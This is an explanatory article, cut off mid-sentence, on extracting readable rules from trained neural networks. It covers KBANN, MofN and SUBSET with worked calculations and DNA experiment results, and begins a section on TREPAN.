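# Extracting rules and logic programs from neural networks: from KBANN to DeepRED and ECLAIRE

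## What it means to extract rules from a neural network

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into IF-THEN rules, a decision tree or a small logic program. The result should give nearly the same answers as the network, in a form people can read. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*. They date the first method to 1988 and describe a busy period in the 1990s, a decline afterward, and a revival in recent years as researchers returned to the problem that networks are opaque.

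Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, attributes this opacity first to the number of parameters, which ran to hundreds or thousands even in the networks of his day. The effect of one input also depends on the values of the others, so nobody can determine it in isolation. And a concept that matters to a doctor or a biologist may correspond to a pattern across many units rather than to a single unit.

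People extract rules from neural networks for several reasons. One is to inspect a network before using it. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, give the examples of medicine, power systems and financial markets, where a hidden malfunction could lead to deaths or large financial losses. Another reason is debugging. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that an opaque model slows the search for the cause of a mistake. A third is to transfer knowledge between systems. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, observe that the results of training are hard to transfer to another network and nearly impossible to transfer directly to a system that is not a network, whereas anyone can copy or edit a rule. Alexander and Mozer (1995) also cite transfer,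 along with explanation. Finally, the rules may replace the network, which is then used only to produce a readable model.

Readable rules can also be learned directly from the data. Craven's reason for extracting them from a network instead is that networks generalise better than the standard rule and tree learners on some problems, and extraction is an attempt to keep some of that advantage.

### One unit, worked by hand

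A feedforward network consists of layers of simple units. The input layer holds the features of an example, the output layer gives the answer, and between them lie one or more hidden layers. Each unit outside the input layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then passes the sum through a squashing function. A common choice is the logistic or sigmoid function,

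activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)),

which turns any sum into an activation between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's answers on the training examples come close to the true ones.

Craven illustrates extraction with a single unit that has five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, coded as 1 and 0. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9:

sum = 6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9.

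The unit counts as "on" when its activation exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the sum is above zero. If x1 is off, the largest possible sum is 4 + 4 − 9 = −1, an activation of 0.27, so the unit stays off. If x1 is on, the result depends on three conditions: x2 on, x3 on and x5 off. When none of them holds, the sum is 6 − 4 − 9 = −7, and each one that holds raises it by 4. One condition gives −3 (activation 0.05), two give 1 (0.73) and three give 5 (0.99). The unit is therefore on when x1 is on and at least two of the three conditions hold. Input x4 has weight zero, so it has no effect.

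Written as rules:

- IF x1 AND x2 AND x3 THEN y
- IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5 THEN y
- IF x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5 THEN y

A rule has a premise, the part after IF, and a conclusion, the part after THEN. The premise consists of terms joined by AND, and each term is a condition on one value. All three rules are valid because, when the premise holds, no setting of the inputs it leaves out can switch the unit off. They are also as general as possible. Without NOT x5, for example, the second rule's premise would allow the sum to fall anywhere from −3 to 5 and would no longer guarantee the conclusion.

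The three rules can be combined into one M-of-N rule: IF x1 AND at least 2 of {x2, x3, NOT x5} THEN y. An M-of-N condition is true when at least M of its N listed conditions are true, so it is an AND when M equals N and an OR when M is 1. Values of M in between can make a rule set much shorter, because a single 5-of-10 condition replaces 252 separate combinations.

This toy example already shows two difficulties. The first is the number of possible premises to search. Each of n yes/no inputs can appear plain, appear negated or be left out, so there are 3ⁿ possible premises, which is 243 for five inputs and about 7 × 10²³ for fifty. The signs of the weights narrow the search. For example, x5 has a negative weight, so it can only appear negated. Craven notes that using the signs this way cuts the count for a single unit to 2ⁿ, which is still exponential.

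The second difficulty arises when the unit feeds another layer. A rule's conclusion is either true or false, but the unit outputs 0.73 in one case and 0.99 in another, and the next layer may respond differently to the two. Towell and Shavlik assume that every unit in a trained network has an activation close to 0 or 1, and note that a steeper squashing function produces such activations. If the sum is multiplied by 5 before the function is applied, the activation of 0.73 becomes 0.99.

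### From examples to a tree, and from a tree to rules

Many extractors collect examples, record the network's outputs or the activations of its hidden units, and pass the resulting table to a program that learns decision trees, usually C4.5 or its successor C5.0. These extractors do no arithmetic on the network's weights.

A decision tree is a series of tests. An example starts at the root, and the result of each test sends it down a branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The learner builds the tree greedily from the top. It tries every test on the examples at hand, keeps the one that best separates the classes, splits the examples accordingly and repeats the procedure on each part. It does not check whether a different first test would have led to a better tree.

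"Best" needs a measure. If a share p_j of the examples in a set S belongs to class j, the information still needed to name the class of one example is

info(S) = − Σ p_j · log₂ p_j,

which is 0 when all examples agree and 1 when two classes are evenly mixed. The gain of a test is info(S) minus the average info of the parts it creates, weighted by their sizes. (C4.5 uses a variant, the gain ratio, by default.)

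Here are ten inputs to the unit above, with x4 left out because its weight is zero.

| Example | x1 | x2 | x3 | x5 | Sum | Unit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | no |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | no |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −7 | no |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | no |
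| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −9 | no |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −5 | no |

Four answers are yes and six are no, so info(S) is 0.97. Testing x1 gains 0.28, testing x2 gains 0.12, and testing x3 or x5 gains 0.05. The learner therefore puts x1 at the root. The three examples with x1 off are all no, so that branch ends in a leaf. Among the seven with x1 on, x2 is now the best test, with a gain of 0.52 against 0.13 for the other two. The three examples with x2 on are all yes, and of the four with x2 off, one is yes and three are no.

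If the user requires at least three examples on each side of a split, the learner cannot divide the last group of four, so it labels that leaf "no" by majority. Such a limit keeps trees small and makes them less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. C4.5 also prunes, replacing a branch with a leaf when its error estimate allows.

Each path from root to leaf now becomes one rule, with the tests along the way as its terms:

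- IF x1 AND x2 THEN yes
- IF x1 AND NOT x2 THEN no
- IF NOT x1 THEN no

The procedure is the same for numerical features, except that the learner also has to choose a threshold. It considers the values that occur in the examples and produces terms such as "cholesterol > 200".

A rule set is a group of rules that work together as a classifier. Rules from a single tree never conflict, because an example can follow only one path. When an extractor pools rules from several trees, an example may satisfy two premises with different conclusions, or satisfy no premise. The rule set then needs a way to resolve conflicts, often a majority vote, and a default answer for examples that no rule covers. A default also shortens the rule set. With "no" as the default, only the first of the three rules above is needed.

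### Flat rule sets and logic programs

The rules so far go from inputs to answer in one step. In a logic program the conclusion of one rule can serve as a condition in another, so that the answer follows through intermediate facts. An invented lending policy shows the difference. As a logic program:

- IF income > 40 THEN solvent
- IF savings > 10 THEN solvent
- IF missed payments > 2 THEN risky
- IF debt > 30 THEN risky
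- IF solvent AND NOT risky THEN approve

As a flat rule set, with "refuse" as the default:

- IF income > 40 AND missed payments ≤ 2 AND debt ≤ 30 THEN approve
- IF savings > 10 AND missed payments ≤ 2 AND debt ≤ 30 THEN approve

The two versions approve exactly the same applicants. As is usual in logic programming, NOT risky means that no rule derives "risky". The flat version is shorter here, but it omits the two concepts that explain the policy, and in other cases it can be much longer. If a conclusion requires five intermediate facts and each has three rules, the program needs 16 rules and the flat version needs 3⁵ = 243.

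Strictly speaking, a flat rule set is a logic program with a single layer, and the best-known extractors for deep networks produce logic programs only in this limited sense. DeepRED learns rules between neighbouring layers, then merges them until only conditions on the inputs remain. ECLAIRE, by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, also produces a flat rule set. Each premise is a conjunction of terms such as "feature 3 > 0.5", a majority vote among the matching rules decides the label, and a default label applies when no rule matches.

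Older methods kept more structure. Craven gives the example of a network with three hidden units that becomes "IF h1 OR h2 OR h3 THEN y", with a further rule for each hidden unit, such as "IF x1 AND x2 THEN h1". A method that Towell and Shavlik built for comparison finds a set P of inputs strong enough to switch a unit on, defines a new term Z for the combinations of inputs that would switch it off again, and writes "IF P AND NOT Z".

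Intermediate facts help a reader only if they mean something, though, and hidden units don't come with labels like "solvent". Towell and Shavlik could label theirs because they built their networks from rules that experts had written, but they had to assume that training didn't change each unit's meaning much.

### Three kinds of method

Researchers classify rule extractors by how much of the network's internal workings they use, a scheme from a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle.

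A decompositional method extracts rules from a network's weights or the activations of its hidden units. It typically finds rules for single units or layers, then combines them into rules from inputs to outputs. The hand calculation above is a small example of this method.

A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules only from its inputs and outputs. The tree grown from the ten examples was produced this way, and the same procedure would have worked on any other classifier.

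An eclectic method combines the two by using some knowledge of the network's internals to help a learner that relates inputs directly to outputs. An example would be noticing that x4 has zero weight, removing its column from the table, and then growing the tree.

The categories are not sharply separated. Zilke and colleagues and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues both classify MofN, the extractor that Towell and Shavlik proposed, as eclectic, although it works on the weights of every hidden and output unit. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes the early work on the same type of network as decompositional. The label is only a rough guide to what a method needs access to.

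### Accuracy and fidelity

Two numbers appear in nearly every experiment on rule extraction. Accuracy compares answers with the truth, and one can compute it for the network as well as for the rules:

accuracy = (examples answered correctly) / (all examples).

Fidelity compares the rules with the network and ignores the truth:

fidelity = (examples on which rules and network give the same answer) / (all examples).

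Suppose we apply the single rule "IF x1 AND x2 THEN yes", with the default "no", to the same ten examples, whose true answers are as follows.

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Network | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Rules | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

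The network is wrong on examples 4, 5 and 8, so its accuracy is 7/10. The rules are wrong only on 5 and 8, so their accuracy is 8/10. They differ from the network only on example 4, so their fidelity is 9/10. When the rules and the network agree on an example, they are either both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of examples on which they disagree, which here is 1/10.

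The tree grew from these same ten examples. Experimenters normally hold some examples back for the test, because testing on the ones used to build the tree can miss disagreements between the rule and the unit. For instance, when x1, x2 and x5 are on and x3 is off, the rule gives yes and the unit gives no, but the table contains no such case. Over all sixteen combinations of the four inputs that matter, the rule and the unit agree on fourteen, or 87.5%.

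Which number matters depends on how the rules will be used. The 8/10 can be enough for someone who plans to replace the network with the rules, but not for someone debugging the network. The network gets example 4 wrong and the rules get it right, so studying the rules would not reveal that mistake.

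## KBANN and MofN: rules put into a network and taken out again

Unlike the examples so far, which began with a trained network, Towell and Shavlik's procedure begins with rules. Experts can often write rules for a problem that are roughly right but miss some cases and get others wrong. To correct such rules with data, the procedure inserts them into a neural network, trains the network on classified examples, and then extracts refined rules from it. The insertion method, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), dates from Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier's 1990 paper, *Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. The extraction method, MofN, followed a year later.

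### Turning rules into weights

KBANN accepts propositional Horn clauses, which are rules with a single conclusion, a premise of terms joined by AND, and no variables. No rule may depend on its own conclusion, even through a chain of other rules. Towell and Shavlik (1994) map these rules onto a network in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. Input facts become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, final conclusions become output units, and each term in a premise becomes a link.

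| Part of the network | Value |
|---|---|
| Link for a plain term | ω |
| Link for a negated term | −ω |
| Bias of an AND unit with P plain terms | (P − ½)·ω |
| Bias of an OR unit | ½·ω |

Towell and Shavlik use ω = 4, a value that worked well in their experiments. They use the same logistic function as before, but subtract the bias from the weighted sum instead of adding it, so the bias acts as a threshold.

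The rule IF B AND C AND D AND NOT E THEN A has three terms that are not negated, so the bias of unit A is 2.5 × 4 = 10. An OR unit for B, C, D and E has four links of weight 4 and a bias of 2.

| Unit | Inputs that are on | Sum − bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | B, C, D | 12 − 10 = 2 | 0.88 |
| AND | B, C | 8 − 10 = −2 | 0.12 |
| AND | B, C, D, E | 8 − 10 = −2 | 0.12 |
| OR | none | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |
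| OR | B | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.88 |
| OR | B, C | 8 − 2 = 6 | 0.998 |

Both units work as intended, although a unit that is "on" can have an activation of 0.88 instead of 1. This shortfall can cause errors in higher layers. An AND unit fed by two hidden units at 0.88 receives a sum of 7.05 against a bias of 6, giving an activation of 0.74. With five such inputs, the sum would be 17.6 against a bias of 18, and the unit would stay off even though all five conditions hold. The rule sets that Towell and Shavlik used avoid this problem because their rules join only a few intermediate conclusions at a time.

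A conclusion that follows from several rules needs extra units. Suppose Y follows from facts 1, 2 and 3 together, and also from facts 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If all seven had direct links of weight 4 to Y, facts 1, 2 and 3 would produce a sum of 12, so the bias would have to be below 12 for them to switch Y on. But then facts 1, 3, 4 and 7, with a sum of 16, would also switch Y on, even though they satisfy neither rule. KBANN therefore gives each rule its own AND unit and makes Y an OR of those units.

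The network now gives the same answers as the rules, but it cannot learn about anything they omit. KBANN therefore adds input units for features that an expert considers relevant, and links of weight zero between all units on neighbouring levels. (A unit's level is the length of the longest path from it to an input.) The user can also request more hidden units. Finally, KBANN adds a small random number to every weight and bias, because units with identical weights would otherwise receive the same corrections.

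### Training on two DNA problems

The network learns by backpropagation, the standard training method, which passes the error at the output back through the layers to compute a correction for each weight. A KBANN network causes difficulties here because it starts out with confident answers, some of them wrong. With the usual squared error, the correction at an output unit is proportional to (d − a)·a·(1 − a), where a is the activation and d the desired value. If the inserted rules lead to an activation of 0.01 where the right answer is 1, this comes to about 0.01, and the mistake barely changes the weights. Towell and Shavlik therefore use the cross-entropy error,

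error = − Σ [d·log₂ a + (1 − d)·log₂(1 − a)].

Its correction is proportional to d − a alone, which is 0.99 in the same case.

They tested the approach on two molecular biology problems that had both approximate rules and classified examples. A DNA sequence is a string of nucleotides, each written as A, G, T or C. The first task is to recognise promoters, short sequences in front of a gene where the protein RNA polymerase binds to the DNA. There are 106 examples, half of them promoters, and each is 57 nucleotides long. With four input units per position, the network has 228 inputs.

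The 14 initial rules came from the biological literature. Under these rules, a promoter needs "contact" and "conformation". Contact requires two binding sites, minus35 and minus10, which lie about 35 and 10 positions before the point where transcription begins. The conformation rules are meant to capture the twist of the DNA helix. All 14 rules require an exact match, and together they classify none of the 106 examples as a promoter. They are 50% accurate only because half the examples are not promoters.

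The second task concerns splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of a gene's code before it makes a protein. The program has to decide whether the middle of a 60-nucleotide sequence is the start of such a stretch, the end of one, or neither. The dataset has 3,190 examples, but Towell and Shavlik had limited computing power, so they used 1,000 chosen at random. The initial rules get 61% right, again mostly by answering "neither".

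The inserted rules help most when examples are scarce. On the promoter problem, KBANN needed about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, while an ordinary network needed more than 50. With small training sets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 points lower than the ordinary network's on both the promoter and splice-junction problems. This advantage shrank as the training sets grew, and on the full splice-junction data the ordinary network's error rate was two points lower.

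Towell and Shavlik also examined the source of KBANN's advantage. Networks with the same units and links but random weights did worse than KBANN. So did ordinary networks whose first links went mainly to the inputs named in the rules, although these beat a fully connected network over much of the range tested. Towell and Shavlik conclude that KBANN benefits from both the right inputs and useful intermediate concepts.

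KBANN doesn't need very good rules. When the experimenters added one irrelevant term for every two terms in the promoter rules, KBANN still beat an ordinary network. Missing knowledge did more damage, and according to Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, KBANN lost its advantage once 25% of the terms were gone. Among errors in individual terms, adding or removing a NOT did the most harm.

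### Two assumptions and an exhaustive search

Extraction assumes that units are nearly on or nearly off and that they keep their meaning during training. Towell and Shavlik report that both assumptions usually held in the networks they inspected. The first was less reliable for units that did not come from rules. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) added hidden units with random starting weights to the splice-junction network, and occasionally had to steepen the squashing function gradually during training to push these units towards 0 or 1. The second assumption can fail when the initial rules lack a concept that the problem requires. Training then changes an existing unit to represent the missing concept, and the unit's old label becomes misleading.

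If the first assumption holds, each link carries either its full weight or nothing, so a unit is on exactly when the weights of its active links sum to more than its bias. Extracting rules then means finding sets of conditions that guarantee this whatever the other inputs are. Saito and Nakano (1988) and Fu (1991), whose method is known as KT, searched for such sets directly. Towell and Shavlik's version is SUBSET, the comparison method described earlier, which writes rules of the form "IF P AND NOT Z".

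In its simplest form the search tries every single link, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on. It writes a rule for each sufficient set and at the end deletes rules that a more general rule already covers. Take unit A again, with weights of 4 for B, C and D and −4 for E, and suppose that training has lowered its bias from 10 to 6. Five premises now guarantee that the unit is on. One of them, B AND C AND D AND NOT E, is redundant because shorter premises cover it, which leaves four rules:

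- IF B AND C AND D THEN A
- IF B AND C AND NOT E THEN A
- IF B AND D AND NOT E THEN A
- IF C AND D AND NOT E THEN A

In the first rule, for instance, even if E is on, the sum is 12 − 4 = 8, which is still above 6. Together the four rules are equivalent to one M-of-N rule, IF at least 3 of {B, C, D, NOT E} THEN A. The original rule required all four conditions, and changing a single number relaxed it to any three.

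This search grows exponentially, as described earlier. In the promoter network, the lowest hidden units have links from all 228 inputs, so there are 2²²⁸, or about 4 × 10⁶⁸, sets of links to check. Every practical version therefore has to limit the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four terms per rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Such a limit would not work for promoters, where one of the initial conformation rules has 17 terms. SUBSET instead limits the number of sets it collects for each unit. With the limits Towell and Shavlik chose, it returned over 300 rules for each of the DNA problems.

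### MofN step by step

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists often contained groups of rules like the four above, which a single M-of-N rule could replace. MofN searches for such rules from the start. It treats links with nearly the same weight as interchangeable, so it only has to count how many are active. The method has six steps.

1. **Cluster.** For each hidden and output unit, MofN starts with every link in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups. It stops when no two groups are closer than 0.25.
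2. **Average.** Every link in a group gets the group's average weight.
3. **Eliminate.** MofN removes groups that cannot change whether the sum exceeds the bias. It then runs the training examples through the network and blocks one group at a time. If blocking a group never switches the unit from on to off or the reverse, MofN removes that group too.
4. **Re-optimise the biases.** The earlier steps may have shifted the point at which a unit switches on. MofN therefore freezes the weights and retrains only the biases, with a squashing function at least five times as steep as before.
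5. **Extract.** Each unit becomes a rule that compares a weighted count of true terms with the bias.
6. **Simplify.** Where possible, MofN replaces the weights and the threshold with plain M-of-N conditions.

Steps 3 and 4 use training examples, so MofN relies on more than the weights. The test in step 3 also removes groups that might affect the result for some input outside the training set. This makes the rules shorter, but they may differ from the network on new examples.

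Towell and Shavlik illustrate the procedure in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* with a unit Z that has seven incoming links and a bias of 10.9. Three links, from A, C and F, have weights of 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0. The other four have weights of 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2. Clustering produces these two groups, and averaging gives each link in the first group a weight of 6.1 and each link in the second a weight of 1.1. The four small links together can add from 0 to 4.4 to the sum.

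| Large links on | Smallest possible sum | Largest possible sum | Unit with bias 10.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 | off |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 | off |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 | on |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 | on |

The number of active large links determines whether the unit switches on in every row, so MofN can delete the small links. The same is true for any bias between 10.5 and 12.2. If the bias were 10, one large link and all four small ones would switch the unit on, so MofN would have to keep the small links. Here the bias needs no further adjustment. Step 5 gives "6.1 × (number of A, C and F that are true) > 10.9". One true term gives 6.1 and two give 12.2, so step 6 turns this into IF at least 2 of {A, C, F} THEN Z.

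Simplification takes more work when two groups survive. Suppose step 5 produces this rule for a unit A:

5.1 × (number true of {B, C, D, E}) + 3.5 × (number true of {X, Y, Z}) > 10.

MofN goes through the possible counts. Two terms from the first group give 10.2, which is enough without the second group. One term gives 5.1 and leaves 4.9 to make up, which takes two terms from the second group (5.1 + 7.0 = 12.1). With none from the first group, all three from the second are needed (10.5). The result is three rules:

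- IF at least 2 of {B, C, D, E} THEN A
- IF at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} AND at least 2 of {X, Y, Z} THEN A
- IF X AND Y AND Z THEN A

These rules would become 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 rules if written without M-of-N conditions. MofN leaves a weighted rule in its weighted form if it would turn into more than five simpler ones. The running time of the whole procedure grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially.

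### How the extracted rules performed

Towell and Shavlik compared MofN with SUBSET and with three systems that use no neural network. C4.5 learned rules from the examples alone. LINUS gave C4.5 extra features that recorded which conclusions of the initial rules were true for each example. EITHER edited the initial rules directly. Towell and Shavlik did not run EITHER, so they took its figures from its developer's thesis.

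The experiments used tenfold cross-validation. The experimenters split the examples into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They ran the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results.

On promoters, MofN's rules were significantly more accurate on test examples than those of every other system, and not significantly different in accuracy from the networks they came from. On splice junctions, the networks, MofN, C4.5 and LINUS were statistically indistinguishable, while SUBSET was much worse. EITHER could not handle the negated terms in the splice-junction rules. Training a network and extracting rules from it was therefore clearly better on only one of the two problems, since C4.5 did about as well on splice junctions without using the experts' rules.

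Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity, and split it according to whether the network's own answer was correct.

| Problem and extractor | Overall fidelity | Where the network was right | Where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |

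All these figures come from the examples used to train the network and to guide MofN's third and fourth steps, so fidelity on new examples could well be lower. In the first row, the overall rate also doesn't lie between the two rates it combines, as it should. Averaging over many trials may explain this.

The last column shows that MofN's rules usually did not reproduce the network's mistakes. This barely affects overall fidelity because mistakes on training examples were rare. The three MofN percentages for splice junctions imply that the network was wrong on only about 3% of the training examples. On promoters, the networks generally learned their training examples perfectly, so the 10% must rest on very few cases. Missing these mistakes limits the rules' use for debugging, as in the earlier ten-example illustration. The splice-junction rules reproduce fewer than a third of the network's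 mistakes, even though their overall fidelity is 93%.

MofN produced far smaller rule sets than SUBSET. Its sets had fewer rules than the experts' initial sets and about the same number of terms, whereas SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 terms for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 terms for splice junctions. The comparison somewhat favours MofN, because Towell and Shavlik counted its weighted rules before simplification, which can split one rule into several. Individual MofN rules were slightly longer than SUBSET's and contained more negated terms. Towell and Shavlik based their claim that people can understand the rules on such counts and on their own reading of the rules. *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1994) still lists how to measure comprehensibility as an open problem.

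### The refined promoter rules

For the final rule set, Towell and Shavlik trained one network on all 106 promoter examples. MofN extracted nine rules from its roughly 3,000 links. The top rule is

IF minus35 AND minus10 THEN promoter.

Four rules define each of the two binding sites, so the result is a small logic program with the experts' own labels. One of the initial rules for minus35 required six exact matches: C at position −37, T at −36, T at −35, G at −34, A at −33 and C at −32. The extracted rule closest to it is

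IF at least 3 of {C at −37, T at −35, G at −34, A at −33, C at −32} THEN minus35.

Training dropped one position and relaxed the rule from six matches out of six to three out of five. This fits the biology, because the initial rules describe the most common nucleotide at each position, and hardly any real promoter matches at every one. Towell and Shavlik add that several hydrogen bonds can form between the DNA and the protein, and that promoter activity can occur once enough of them do. An M-of-N rule expresses this condition directly.

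One of the minus10 rules also lists nucleotides that must not occur:

IF at least 2 of {C at −12, A at −11, T at −7} AND none of {A or G at −12, C, G or T at −11, C or G at −7} THEN minus10.

The second list requires A at −11, because it excludes everything else at that position. Only three combinations at positions −12, −11 and −7 then satisfy the rule: C-A-T, C-A-A and T-A-T. An initial rule for the same three positions accepted only T-A-T. Under the extracted rule, a T at −7 counts in favour of a binding site, an A there is neutral, and a C or G rules the site out.

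"Conformation" has also disappeared from the rules. EITHER dropped the conformation rules too, and LINUS rarely used them. Towell and Shavlik conclude that the nucleotides outside the two binding sites matter less than the conformation hypothesis suggested, and they present this as an example of using machine learning to test a biological theory. The agreement among the three systems shows that MofN didn't cause the deletion, but it is weaker evidence about biology because all three learned from the same 106 sequences.

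Five of the eight binding-site rules are harder to read because they kept their weights and thresholds. One of them adds 3.8 for each match with one pattern and 3.0 for each match with a second, subtracts 3.0 for each match with a third, and fires when the total exceeds 10. Towell and Shavlik call their rules "somewhat murky", though biologists already used a similar format, the weight matrix.

SUBSET's rules for the same network are harder to understand as a whole, even in a shortened version with an error rate of about 25%. Three of its minus35 rules amount to a 2-of-3 condition on intermediate terms that SUBSET created, which have no biological name. Its twelve minus10 rules approximate a 3-of-7 condition, but a reader has to work this out.

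### Why rules can beat their network

On splice junctions, MofN's rules made slightly fewer errors on test examples than the networks they came from. The difference was not significant, but earlier tests on promoters had shown a similar one. Towell and Shavlik attribute the rules' lower error to overfitting in the networks. A trained network has many links with small weights, which pick up chance patterns in the training examples. MofN removes these patterns by deleting most of the links.

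They offer three pieces of evidence. When they changed the training procedure for promoters to reduce overfitting, the networks improved while the rules stayed about the same, so the rules lost their advantage. The gap between performance on training and test examples was also smaller for the rules than for the networks. Finally, other researchers had found that pruning superfluous links can improve a network's performance on new examples, and extraction looks like an extreme form of pruning.

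They ran a more controlled test on the MONKS problems, an artificial benchmark with 432 possible examples described by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. Because the correct rules are known, the experimenters could damage them in chosen ways and check whether the system recovered them. In the first problem, an example is a "monk" if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red, which takes four short rules to express. In the second, exactly two of six conditions must hold. Ordinary rules need 15 premises with six terms each to express this, but one rule with M-of-N conditions is enough: IF at least 2 of the six AND NOT at least 3 of the six THEN monk.

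Towell and Shavlik made five damaged versions of the first rule set and fifteen of the second. They deleted terms, added irrelevant ones, replaced correct terms with wrong ones, or changed the number of terms required. They inserted each damaged rule set into a network, trained the network on a small share of the examples and extracted rules. They then enlarged the training set until the network, MofN's rules and SUBSET's rules each classified all 432 examples correctly, or no examples were left to add. They averaged the results over 25 repetitions.

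In all but one of the plotted cases, MofN's rules became fully correct with fewer training examples than the network did. In those cases, the network already classified all its training examples correctly, and its remaining errors came from many small links acting together on examples it hadn't seen. This is good evidence for the overfitting explanation, because the correct answer for every possible example is known here.

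MofN recovered the original rules exactly in four of the five versions of the first problem, and in the fifth its rules included a few useless terms. It found the correct rules for the second problem whenever it could learn that problem. SUBSET was erratic. It occasionally needed fewer examples than the network, but in one version of the first problem it never produced correct rules, although the network reliably learned the concept from half the examples.

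In seven of the fifteen versions of the second problem, the network failed to learn even its training data, and the plots leave these cases out. One swapped term was enough to cause this failure. An ordinary network with random starting weights learned the second problem reliably from 47% of the examples, so in these seven cases the inserted rules were worse than none. The network got stuck in a state that no small change to the weights could improve, although Towell and Shavlik had hoped that training would override the bad rules and the network would learn from scratch. The MofN rules extracted from such a network were also rarely correct.

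Reduced overfitting explains why rules can beat their own network, but not why they beat EITHER on promoters. Towell and Shavlik suggest two reasons for that. One is that a network can adjust a rule in very small steps, while a system that edits rules directly has to add or remove whole terms. The other is that M-of-N conditions may suit DNA. Even the experts' initial splice-junction rules contained one, which requires at least six of ten neighbouring positions to be C or T. The second MONKS problem also suits M-of-N conditions. Every test except the first MONKS problem therefore favoured the kind of rule that MofN produces, and Towell and Shavlik ask for tests on a wider range of problems.

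### Networks that did not start as rules

MofN needs weights that fall into a few groups. A KBANN network starts out with weights of 4, −4 and nearly 0, and training spreads these values out but doesn't completely erase the groups. There is no reason to expect such groups in a network that starts with random weights, and Shavlik acknowledges that MofN works well only on knowledge-based networks. He mentions one remedy, Nowlan and Hinton's soft weight-sharing, which pulls weights into clusters during training. It improved MofN's results on ordinary networks, but it can't help with a network that has already been trained without it.

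Towell and colleagues added hidden units to the splice-junction network to supply concepts missing from the initial rules. Each new unit took input from a window of 20 neighbouring nucleotides and was linked to only one output. The additions made both the network and the extracted rules more accurate. The rules again did slightly better than the network on test examples and worse on training examples. Nobody knew what the new units stood for, so the researchers labelled each one with the stretch of DNA it covered. The rules for these units were short, with at most six terms, and fairly stable. Of the 20 terms in one representative set, 14 reappeared in at least six of the other nine cross-validation runs. Someone with biological knowledge would still have to work out what the rules mean.

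Adding units also means deciding how many to add and where. Opitz and Shavlik (1997) addressed this with REGENT, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for a network structure that explains the training examples while changing the experts' rules as little as possible. REGENT extends KBANN but still requires an expert to write an approximate set of rules as a starting point.

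## TREPAN: a decision tree grown by questioning the network

TREPAN works on networks whose weights do not fall into groups, because it does not use the weights. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) treat extraction as an ordinary learning problem, where the function to learn is the one the network computes and the result is a decision tree. Most learners have a fixed set of labelled examples, but TREPAN can generate any input and get its class from the network, as often as needed. Learning theorists call such a request a membership query, and the network, which answers it, is the oracle.

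Craven turned to queries because earlier extractors worked only on certain networks or produced unmanageable rule sets on large ones. Some required a special architecture or training procedure, and a user who switches to such a network to get readable rules may lose the accuracy that made a network attractive. Methods that describe each unit separately need units that are nearly on or off, and their rule sets tend to grow with the network, even when the function it computes is no more complicated. TREPAN needs only inputs made of feature values and outputs that it can sort into classes, so it also works on a nearest-neighbour classifier or a group of networks that vote.

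### Drawing new inputs

TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's predictions, then grows a tree from the top down, much as C4.5 does. In C4.5, every split divides the examples further, so the tests near the bottom are chosen using very few of them. TREPAN sets a minimum number of examples for every node. If the minimum is 1,000 and only 40 training examples reach a node, TREPAN draws 960 new inputs and has the network classify them.

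These inputs should resemble real ones, or the tree will describe the network's behaviour in places where no data occur. TREPAN therefore models each feature from the training examples. For a discrete feature it uses the observed frequencies. For a numerical feature it places a small bell curve over each of the m observed values μ_j and averages the curves:

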